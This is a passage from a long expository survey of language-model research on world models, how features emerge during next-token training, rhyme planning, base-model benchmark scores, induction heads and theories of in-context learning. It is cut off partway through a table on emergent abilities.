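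Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a small editing test on dates. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model the title and creator of a song, a film or a book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade. Setting a single neuron to different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases. This shows that the neuron can influence a date, but it is much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, which changed a particular square and produced the matching set of legal moves. They themselves said that their maps and timelines were only basic ingredients of a causal world model.

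### Good directions from an incoherent map

A year later, an experiment with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can represent locations accurately and still lack a coherent map. The paper starts from a weakness in the usual test, which counts how often a model's predictions are legal. In a version of Connect Four where players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that always gives all seven columns the same probability will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

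They proposed two tests that cover more than the next move. Suppose each column holds only four disks and a game is written as a list of column numbers. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after lists that lead to the same board, such as 1-2 and 2-1. The distinction test checks whether it distinguishes lists that lead to different boards, such as 1-1-1 and 1-1-2. Any column is a legal next move on either board, but only the second board has room for two more disks in column 1, so the model should accept the continuation 1-1 only after 1-1-2. A model that ignores the board passes the compression test because it accepts every continuation, but it fails the distinction test for the same reason.

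Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained from scratch on routes through Manhattan, with next-token prediction as the only objective. Each route consisted of a start and a destination, taken from a real taxi ride, and a series of compass directions that the researchers computed to connect them. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

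The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest possible route 97% of the time when given a start and destination it had not seen together. The models did much worse on the new tests. The table also includes the two versions of Othello-GPT, which Vafa and colleagues tested in the same way. The last column shows the results when a random legal move replaced the model's choice 10% of the time.

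| Training data | Compression: same continuations accepted after equivalent lists | Distinction: share of distinguishing continuations recognized | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes, shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Taxi routes, simulated traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Taxi routes, random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
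| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

We would expect some of the low scores from the training objective. A perfect predictor of shortest paths gives no probability to a legal turn that makes the trip longer, so it would also miss many of the continuations in the distinction test. Detours lead to contexts that never occur among shortest paths, so the loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions there.

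That doesn't explain why the model trained on random walks failed the compression test for half of the states. The test is strict, since a model fails if, after the equivalent route, it gives a probability below 1% to even one turn in any of 30 sampled continuations.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes to test whether the model had an accurate map and only made random slips in following it. Their algorithm added false streets only when a route required them. The reconstructed map included streets that ran in a different direction from their compass label and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. The researchers then took correct routes, introduced random errors at the same rate as the model's, and ran the algorithm again. This second map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random slips.

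The Othello results suggest that the training data is part of the explanation. The networks had the same architecture, but the one trained on random games passed both tests and the one trained on championship games failed them. The random games included legal moves that experts would avoid, but they also far outnumbered the championship games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

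Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to large language models. Most of these models had further training after next-token prediction, so the results don't isolate its effect. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it often accepted a statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements possible, which gave it a compression score of only 21%.

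### Orbits without Newton's law

A model might also represent the state of its world well enough to continue a sequence, but not use that state when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an inductive bias probe. It measures how a model generalizes from a small amount of new training, rather than reading the model's activations as "probe" might suggest.

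The simplest case is a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The token R moves it one step right, and L moves it one step left. The lists R and R-R-L both end at position 2. The experimenters label each position 0 or 1 at random, train the model further on a few lists with their labels, and examine its predictions for other lists. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model generalizes from position, it should give R and R-R-L the same label every time, and it should often give different labels to lists that end at different positions.

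In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, from geometric patterns, but it took Newton's mechanics to explain them and to solve other problems. To test whether the transformer had learned mechanics as well as orbital patterns, the researchers trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

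The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit given numbers, to the predictions for five different samples of solar systems, and got a different formula for each. One formula had the force vary with cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and not depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

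That comparison model had an important advantage. The path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a model that sees only positions has little information about that mass, which it needs to predict the force. But this explains only part of the failure. A model that applied Newton's law with a poor estimate of the mass would still predict forces that fall with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas did this. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it used different rules of thumb for different samples. They mention a 2023 study in which a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture.

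### What it means to have a world model

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a model has a world model, and that different tests can lead to different conclusions. Othello is the clearest example. The network trained on random games did well with linear probes, with edits, and on the compression and distinction tests. But a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on random Othello games did badly on the inductive bias probe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating lists of moves that lead to the same board alike, about the same as an untrained network. It scored 0.62 for separating different boards, below the untrained network's 0.84.

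These results are compatible because the tests use different definitions of "has a world model". In probing studies, a network has one if its activations contain enough information to reconstruct the state. *MetaOthello* describes this as the working definition that recent research has converged on. It is a modest standard, and Llama-2's representations of places meet it fairly well. Editing the activations tests the stronger claim that the network uses the representation to make its predictions, as the definition at the start of this section requires. The Othello and chess experiments support that claim for small networks trained only on next-token prediction. There is much less evidence for it in language models' representations of the world at large.

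The compression and distinction tests measure a model's behaviour rather than its internal representations. A model passes if its predictions fit a single consistent world over long continuations. Othello-GPT passes after training on random games, but the taxi models don't, even though probes can recover the current location from their activations. So the evidence supports neither the general claim that next-token training produces a coherent world model nor the claim that it can't.

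The inductive bias probe instead tests whether a model generalizes from the state of the world when it learns a new task. Next-token training never directly rewards this, and the models that Vafa and colleagues tested on orbits and Othello mostly failed to do it. When the Othello models failed, they tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When trained to output the whole board, models using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

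## How does training on the next token build features that do not help predict it?

During a game of Othello, some discs could change colour without affecting which moves are legal next, so a network could predict the next move perfectly without representing those discs. Probes can still recover many of them from Othello-GPT's activations, although less accurately than discs that do affect the legal moves.

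The colour may matter several moves later, but a transformer could recompute it then from the list of moves. So its later usefulness doesn't explain why gradient descent puts it into the activations at a position where it doesn't affect the prediction.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) look for the explanation in the training signal. They define a feature as any quantity that a linear probe can read from the residual stream, and they call a feature useless at a given position if an optimal predictor of the next token would not need it there.

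### Three routes for the training signal

Training lowers the sum of the losses at all positions in a text, so the loss on the next token is only one of the things that shape the activations at a given position. Suppose a feature in the activations at move 20 of an Othello game records the colour of the disc on D3. Training can strengthen this feature in three ways.

If the colour of the disc on D3 affects which moves are legal at move 21, computing it at move 20 directly helps predict that move. In pre-caching, computing the colour at move 20 helps with later predictions. Attention at move 30 can read the activations from move 20, so the loss at move 30 also affects what the network computes at move 20. Circuit sharing occurs because the network uses the same weights at every position. If D3 affects the legal moves at move 35, training will build weights that work out its colour there, and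 those weights also run at move 20.

The three routes account for the whole gradient, the set of weight changes that training computes from the loss:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

Rofin and colleagues separate the terms by computing the gradient twice, once normally and once with the chosen activations held constant so that no gradient passes through them. The second calculation gives the shared term. Subtracting it from the first leaves the direct term, which comes from the loss on the next token, and the pre-cached term, which comes from losses on later tokens.

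They can also switch routes off during training. To remove pre-caching, they use myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). Later positions still read the activations at earlier ones, but the losses at later positions can't change how the network computes those activations. To remove circuit sharing, they use one set of weights up to a chosen position and a different set after it.

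### A task that requires pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues designed a task called Conditioned Majority to show what happens without pre-caching. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens all repeat the token that most often followed A in the random part, with ties broken at random. For example, in A B C A B A C A B C, B follows A three times and C follows it once, so the next ten tokens are all B.

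A two-layer transformer can solve this in two steps. In the first layer, attention at each position reads the previous token, and the network marks the position if that token was A. In the second layer, attention from the end of the random part collects the tokens at the marked positions. Nothing helps predict the next random token, including these marks, so the direct route doesn't train the network to make them.

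Small transformers trained in the ordinary way predicted the first token after the random part with 99% accuracy, compared with 76% for those trained without pre-caching. In a simpler task, the answer is the most frequent token so far. One layer of attention can find it without any marks prepared in advance, and models trained without pre-caching were right 96% to 100% of the time.

The task shows that pre-caching can be necessary, but not that every successful model learns the intended marks through pre-caching. When the two halves of the sequence had separate weights, the marks came from pre-caching. With ordinary shared weights, no route clearly dominated, and Rofin and colleagues suspect the network found a less robust shortcut.

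### Othello discs that do not matter yet

The researchers measured how much each route contributed to the features of an ordinary network trained on Othello. They first trained a six-layer transformer on random games and fitted linear probes to read the board from its activations. They then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and order of games. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the probe's reading towards its value in the finished network, and added up these contributions over the run. A positive total means the route helped build the feature.

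A disc counted as useful for the next prediction if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. Only the totals' signs and relative sizes matter.

| Route | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
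| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For discs that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected from its definition. The other two influences are positive, and the shared one is probably larger. So the network seems to represent these discs mainly because it uses the same weights at positions where such discs do matter, and to a lesser extent because later predictions use the information.

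This helps explain why the networks that Vafa and colleagues studied, which were trained on Othello, tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The direct route strengthens only the features that distinguish boards with different legal moves. The other features receive a weaker training signal in total, so the network learns them less well.

The measurements come from a single network, cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth turn, and varied a good deal over the course of the game. The small pre-cached influence may also understate how much the network depends on pre-caching. When Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello network without it, training was less stable, the network never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, and probes recovered the board much less accurately.

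### Syntax and story position

The results on natural language were more mixed. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on next-token prediction, using 64-token passages from TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 without pre-caching.

However, probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, and most of the training signal for these features came by the direct route. Grammar helps predict the very next word. After "the", for example, that word is probably a noun or an adjective, so a model that represents "the" as a determiner can predict it better.

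One feature did depend more on pre-caching, at least in the middle layers. It represented a token's position in the original story, which the model had to infer because each passage started at a random point. A model can use this position to tell whether a story is just beginning or about to end. But this feature alone can't explain the whole difference in loss, and the experiment doesn't show what else the models without pre-caching lacked.

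### Preparation or breadcrumbs?

Researchers had already found that a language model's activations at one token often contain information about tokens further ahead. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which training makes the model compute something now because it will be useful later. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the features that best predict the next token happen to be useful for later tokens too, so the model computes information that helps later without having been trained to do so. A feature for "this is a recipe" helps to predict the next word and will probably still help twenty words later.

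Myopic training can distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs because it removes only pre-caching. Wu and colleagues first confirmed that transformers can learn to pre-cache, using an artificial task in which the network outputs numbers. The correct output was usually the current input, *x*, but with a small probability it was the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten inputs, which is too much for the network to calculate in one step. The ordinary network learned to compute sin(10*x*) as soon as each input arrived. It did so even when the probability was 1%, so that about 90% of these values were never needed. The myopic network did little better than one that always outputs zero.

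Ordinary text required much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, only on next-token prediction. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which never rewards a model for preparing for later tokens. A third model, which could use only the current token, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text.

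They also tested whether preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model less accurate on the next one. They trained a new model that took its information about earlier tokens from the finished ordinary model, so training could optimize all of the new model's own computation for predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all.

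Preparation seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues gave Pythia base models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters more next-token training, either ordinary or myopic. Myopic training did worse than ordinary training, by a margin that grew with model size. But size can't be the only factor, because removing pre-caching raised the loss of the tiny story models by 0.76, over six times the increase in the far larger GPT-2 model. Those two experiments differed in data, architecture and amount of training, and Wu and colleagues treat pre-caching as a property of the architecture and the data together.

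Rofin and colleagues then tested the breadcrumbs explanation on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained language model from Google. It was too expensive to retrain, so they estimated the balance between routes from the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effects on the model's predictions:

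Q = total change in the predictions of later tokens ÷ change in the prediction of the next token

A high Q suggests that a feature owes more to pre-caching than to the direct route, and a low Q suggests the opposite. Features at both extremes were often about code or formal structure. One for class and method definitions in programs had a Q above 13,000, while one for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011.

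Next, they trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the same activations. The map relied less on features with a high Q than on features with a low Q. This favours breadcrumbs, because if look-ahead came from pre-caching, the map should have relied most on features with a high Q. The result is a correlation across thousands of features, based on what a linear map can predict in general text. A model could still prepare for particular words in situations that call for it, such as rhyming verse.

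### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before Haiku had produced any of the second line, its activations at the line break contained a representation of "rabbit".

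When the researchers suppressed this representation, Haiku ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The earlier words in the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

The interventions matter because decoding a future word is weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model has nothing to plan. The paper therefore sets two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. After "The capital of Texas",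 a model may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to say "Austin" two words later. But the model would say "is" first whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning.

Haiku met both conditions, but it is not a base model. The experiment also covered only a few examples, and outside researchers can't repeat it because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### Do base models plan?

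Maar and colleagues developed a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, including base and instruction-tuned versions. For a pair of rhyme sounds, they subtracted the average activations for first lines ending in one sound from the average for lines ending in the other. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the activations shifted towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

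This changed the rhyme in base models as well as tuned ones. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, except for the base versions of two small models, Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. Only the rest of the second line could then guide them to the right sound. All the models, base and tuned, produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while the activations were shifted towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. The models also chose between "a" and "an" to suit an answer they had not yet produced, and this choice changed when the researchers shifted the activations towards a different answer.

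So models can plan in this limited sense without further training, although it seems to help. The instruction-tuned versions generally rhymed better and showed stronger planning than the base versions, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

Other results give less support to the idea that models plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The study found no sign that the model carried a plan over from the first line, and suggested that it improvised the rhyme near the end from local cues of sound and theme.

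Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These models did plan one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activated features for "accountant" and therefore wrote "an". When the researchers switched these features off, "an" became less likely. In couplets, however, the models usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, they used attention to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

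Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme, so the model had planned ahead. It also changed some of the words in between. But when Hanna and Ameisen pushed a model towards a new rhyme at the last word, it succeeded about equally often whether the preceding words had been written for the new rhyme or the old one, so those words had done little to prepare for the new rhyme.

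The two studies reach different conclusions, but both results would follow if these models slightly favour words that suit the rhyme and rarely build a whole line around it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight preference for such words in the second line could produce a result above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and pushed the model towards the rhyme, which would hide a slight preference. Maar and colleagues also found it harder to make a model plan for a particular word than for a sound. Shifting Gemma2 9B between "light" and "night" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points, compared with 50 for the larger Gemma3 27B.

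### Rhymes and the training objective

Planning a rhyme is compatible with the breadcrumbs result, because planning concerns what a representation does in the finished model, while pre-caching and breadcrumbs concern why training produced it. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind chooses words that lead up to it, so a model that guesses the rhyme will predict those words better. Within the second line, a representation of the rhyme can therefore help predict the very next token, and the direct route can strengthen it. At the line break, where the next word may be "His", the representation is more likely to depend on pre-caching or circuit sharing. This remains a conjecture, because none of these rhyme studies traced the features back through training.

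The objective might also make such planning weak. Hanna and Ameisen point to teacher forcing, in which the model always continues from the training text rather than from its own predictions. If the text says "an accountant" and the model predicts "a", its loss is higher on that token, but it still gets "an" as context for predicting "accountant". They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from whatever it wrote. This might partly explain why further-trained models plan more, but the comparison by Maar and colleagues doesn't show which part of further training made the difference.

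How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial tasks. In models trained on strings from a formal grammar, the computation before the first output token was mostly related to the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths through a graph, it also contained a good deal of information about later tokens, even when next-token prediction was the only objective.

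There may be a limit to how many steps ahead training can teach a model to plan. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a path-finding task in which a model has to name the first step towards a target and gets no credit for the steps in between. Each training run used problems of a single length. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and extra layers didn't help. GPT-4o, a chat model, reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

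Xu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is discovering the strategy. Their models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, but those trained directly on eight-step problems never did better than guessing. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of short and long problems. With only long problems, a model gets no credit until the whole chain of internal steps works, so gradient descent has little signal for learning the first step.

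## What can a model do before any further training?

People usually judge a language model by whether it can answer questions, write programs and solve problems. A base model can do much of this if the prompt makes a correct answer the likely continuation.

### Three kinds of prompt

The simplest prompt is an unfinished text. After "Preheat the oven to", a base model will probably continue with a temperature and then the rest of a recipe. A bare question works less reliably. After "What is the capital of Kenya?", the model may answer, but it may also write "What is the capital of Uganda?", because many web pages contain lists of quiz questions.

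A few-shot prompt starts with a few completed examples of a task. For instance, "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:" makes "pomme" a very likely next word, although the prompt never mentions French or translation.

A prompt can also take the form of a dialogue. It might introduce a conversation between a visitor and a librarian, give the visitor's question, and end with the librarian's name and a colon. The likely continuation is the librarian's answer. But a base model may then write the visitor's next question, since a real transcript would contain one, so the program running the model has to cut the text off after the answer.

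### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, could do some tasks without further training, but not well. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage, it scored 55, where 100 means the words of every answer match the reference. The best systems, which were trained on the task, scored more than 35 points higher.

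*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and reported its results with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Its CoQA score was 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with many. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% and then 71.2%. At the time, 71.2% was the best result for any system that answered without looking anything up, including systems trained on the task.

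GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, including one on whether one statement follows from another and two on reading comprehension. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and compared them on 42 benchmarks. The average score without examples in the prompt improved steadily with size, and the score with examples improved faster, so larger models made better use of the examples.

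A model might learn a new task from the examples or recognize one it learned during training. The French prompt looks like recognition, since the web has many vocabulary lists. Brown and colleagues deliberately used the term "in-context learning" to cover both. They also pointed out that a prompt without examples can be unfairly hard, because even a person may not know what format the answer should have. Some of the improvement from examples may come from showing the model what format to use.

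### Base models in 2025 and 2026

Several developers of open models still publish scores for their base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and compares them with earlier and competing ones. The table shows scores out of 100 for four models before and after further training. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, HumanEval consists of exercises in writing short Python functions, and MATH consists of competition math problems.

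| Model | Knowledge (MMLU), base → finished | Code (HumanEval), base → finished | Mathematics (MATH), base → finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 76 → 77 | 29 → 44 | 31 → 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 → 85 | 66 → 83 | 57 → 80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 → 75 | 62 → 79 | 47 → 87 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 77 → 86 | 66 → 92 | 44 → 96 |

The comparison is rough, because the base and finished scores come from separate test suites. The base figure for MMLU is a plain average of four subject groups, and the finished models were tested on a version of HumanEval with stricter checks. Small differences, including Gemma's apparent loss of knowledge, may therefore mean little. But the difference between knowledge and mathematics is large, since further training changed the knowledge scores by at most 9 points and raised the mathematics scores by 18 to 52.

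The finished Olmo model in the table, Olmo 3.1 Think, writes out long reasoning before it answers, which probably accounts for much of its improvement in mathematics. A single attempt can also understate a base model's ability, since the model may find the right answer in one of many attempts.

Newer base models score higher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its largest base model scored 76.8 on HumanEval and 64.5 on MATH. With five examples in the prompt, the model answered 85.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with GPT-3's 71.2%. A smaller base model from September 2026, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), did slightly better on HumanEval (79.4) and slightly worse on MATH (61.1). It fell further behind on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, scoring 42.3 against the larger model's 55.2. The larger model has about three times as many parameters, so recall of obscure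 facts may depend more on size than programming does. But the two models also differ in data and design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Induction heads

In-context learning needs a mechanism that uses the earlier part of a prompt to predict what comes next. The best understood one involves a pair of attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens.

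Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other tokens, and then A again. When the network processes B, a head in an early layer records in B's residual stream that the previous token was A. The same step marked positions after A in the Conditioned Majority task. When the network reaches the second A, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the earlier position with that record, which is B's. It copies B's identity into the residual stream at the second A, and this raises the score of B as the next token.

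*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses the example of a text that already contains "The cat sat on the mat". When "The cat" appears again, induction heads make "sat" more likely, then "on", and so on to the end of the sentence. Because the weights contain the procedure rather than the particular pair of tokens, it also works for a name that never occurred in training. As with GPT-2's copying of lists, the objective explains why training would build such a circuit, but researchers had to look inside the network to learn how it works.

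Literal copying can't complete the French prompt, because "pomme" hasn't appeared yet. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* claims more broadly that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, in large models as well as small ones. One way they could do so is through a looser version of the rule, described in the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one. At "apple:", such a head might attend to "pain" because it followed another English food word, and pass on the information that a French food word comes next. Some other part of the network would have to supply "pomme". The survey notes that this account covers only attention heads, not feedforward layers.

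Experiments that remove induction heads support the narrower claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested small language models, apparently Qwen2.5 base models, on artificial token sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the context. With the output of every induction head set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another mechanism as well. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

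The same study points out that the simple rule can be ambiguous in ordinary text. If a document mentions both New York and New Orleans, the rule gives two answers after "New". A useful induction head therefore has to use more of the context than the last token, and the researchers looked for heads whose attention adapts to that wider context.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed how an induction head forms during training, using a minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training could move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that 3 of these accounted for the induction head's formation. The time it took to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context made it take about four times as long.

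### In-context learning as inference about the task

Another account of in-context learning starts from the training data. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that it arises because documents are coherent over long stretches. A biography continues as a biography and a price list as a price list. A model that infers early on what sort of document it is reading can predict the rest better. When it later receives a few-shot prompt, the same inference picks out whatever the examples have in common. In symbols:

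P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(next token | prompt, task)

The sum runs over all the tasks that the prompt might come from. Suppose a prompt lists countries with cities, and the task is either to name each country's capital or to name its largest city. The model starts with a probability of 0.9 for capitals and 0.1 for largest cities. The examples "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" fit both tasks equally well, so the probabilities stay the same.

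The next example is "Australia: Sydney". Someone listing largest cities would write this with a probability of, say, 0.95, while someone listing capitals would write it only by mistake, with a probability of 0.05. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for largest cities and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for capitals. Dividing 0.095 by the total, 0.14, gives the largest-city task a probability of about 0.68. Another example, "Turkey: Istanbul", raises this to about 0.98, so after "Brazil:" the model should predict São Paulo rather than Brasília.

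This is the same calculation that updates a belief state, where the hidden state includes the task. Riechers and colleagues later made the same argument for next-token training in general.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial corpus that they built to have this kind of coherence. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learned in context after training on it. LSTMs have no induction heads, so these heads can't be the only possible mechanism. Larger models were better at learning in context even when their training loss was the same, so the loss alone did not determine this ability. As with large language models, the order of the examples affected the results, and in some cases the models did better with no examples.

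Later evidence for the Bayesian account is mixed. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes research in which transformers' predictions came close to those of an exact Bayesian predictor. But *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a 2024 finding that language models violate a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter.

The condition, known as the martingale property, rules out predictable changes in a prediction. For example, someone predicting a series of coin flips might give heads a probability of 0.6, then raise it to 0.64 if the next flip is heads or lower it to 0.54 if it is tails. Weighted by their own probabilities for heads and tails, the new predictions average 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6, the same as before. If the average were 0.65, they would expect to raise their prediction, and a Bayesian would already have raised it.

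A violation shows that these models are not exact Bayesian predictors for data of this kind. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they infer tasks from text. Order matters in most text, so a network that predicts text well may have learned to give order some weight even where order is irrelevant.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

A third account is that a model learns from its prompt in much the same way that it was trained. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues that describes language models as implicitly performing gradient descent. The weights stay fixed while the model reads the prompt, so the claim is that attention computes what gradient descent would have computed on the examples in the prompt.

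A small example shows how this is possible. Take two examples of a numerical task, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and suppose we want to predict the output for 3. We could fit a rule of the form y = wx by gradient descent on the squared error. Starting from w = 0, one step with a step size of 0.2 gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Now consider a simplified attention head. It compares the current input with each earlier input by multiplying them, uses the result to weight the earlier output, and adds everything up:

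0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6

The two sums contain the same terms in a different order, so they are equal for any examples. The attention head makes the same prediction as a trained rule would, although no weight has changed. More layers could carry out more steps.

This shows what attention can compute, but ordinary attention also rescales its comparisons to add up to 1, and language isn't a regression problem. *AutoElicit* reports that in work from 2022, networks trained to learn in context made almost the same predictions as predictors fitted by gradient descent. But matching predictions are limited evidence, because a Bayesian predictor and gradient descent can give identical answers on simple regression problems. Finding out which method a network uses requires looking at its internal computation.

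The accounts can be compatible. The Bayesian account describes what a good predictor should infer from a prompt, while induction heads and gradient descent are proposed mechanisms for making that inference. The evidence in language models is more direct for induction heads than for gradient descent, because removing induction heads removes the ability on at least some tasks.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

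The average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, but their scores on particular tasks do not always improve as smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On their account, extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability.

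In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Loss on the whole answer, in bits |
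|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.7 |

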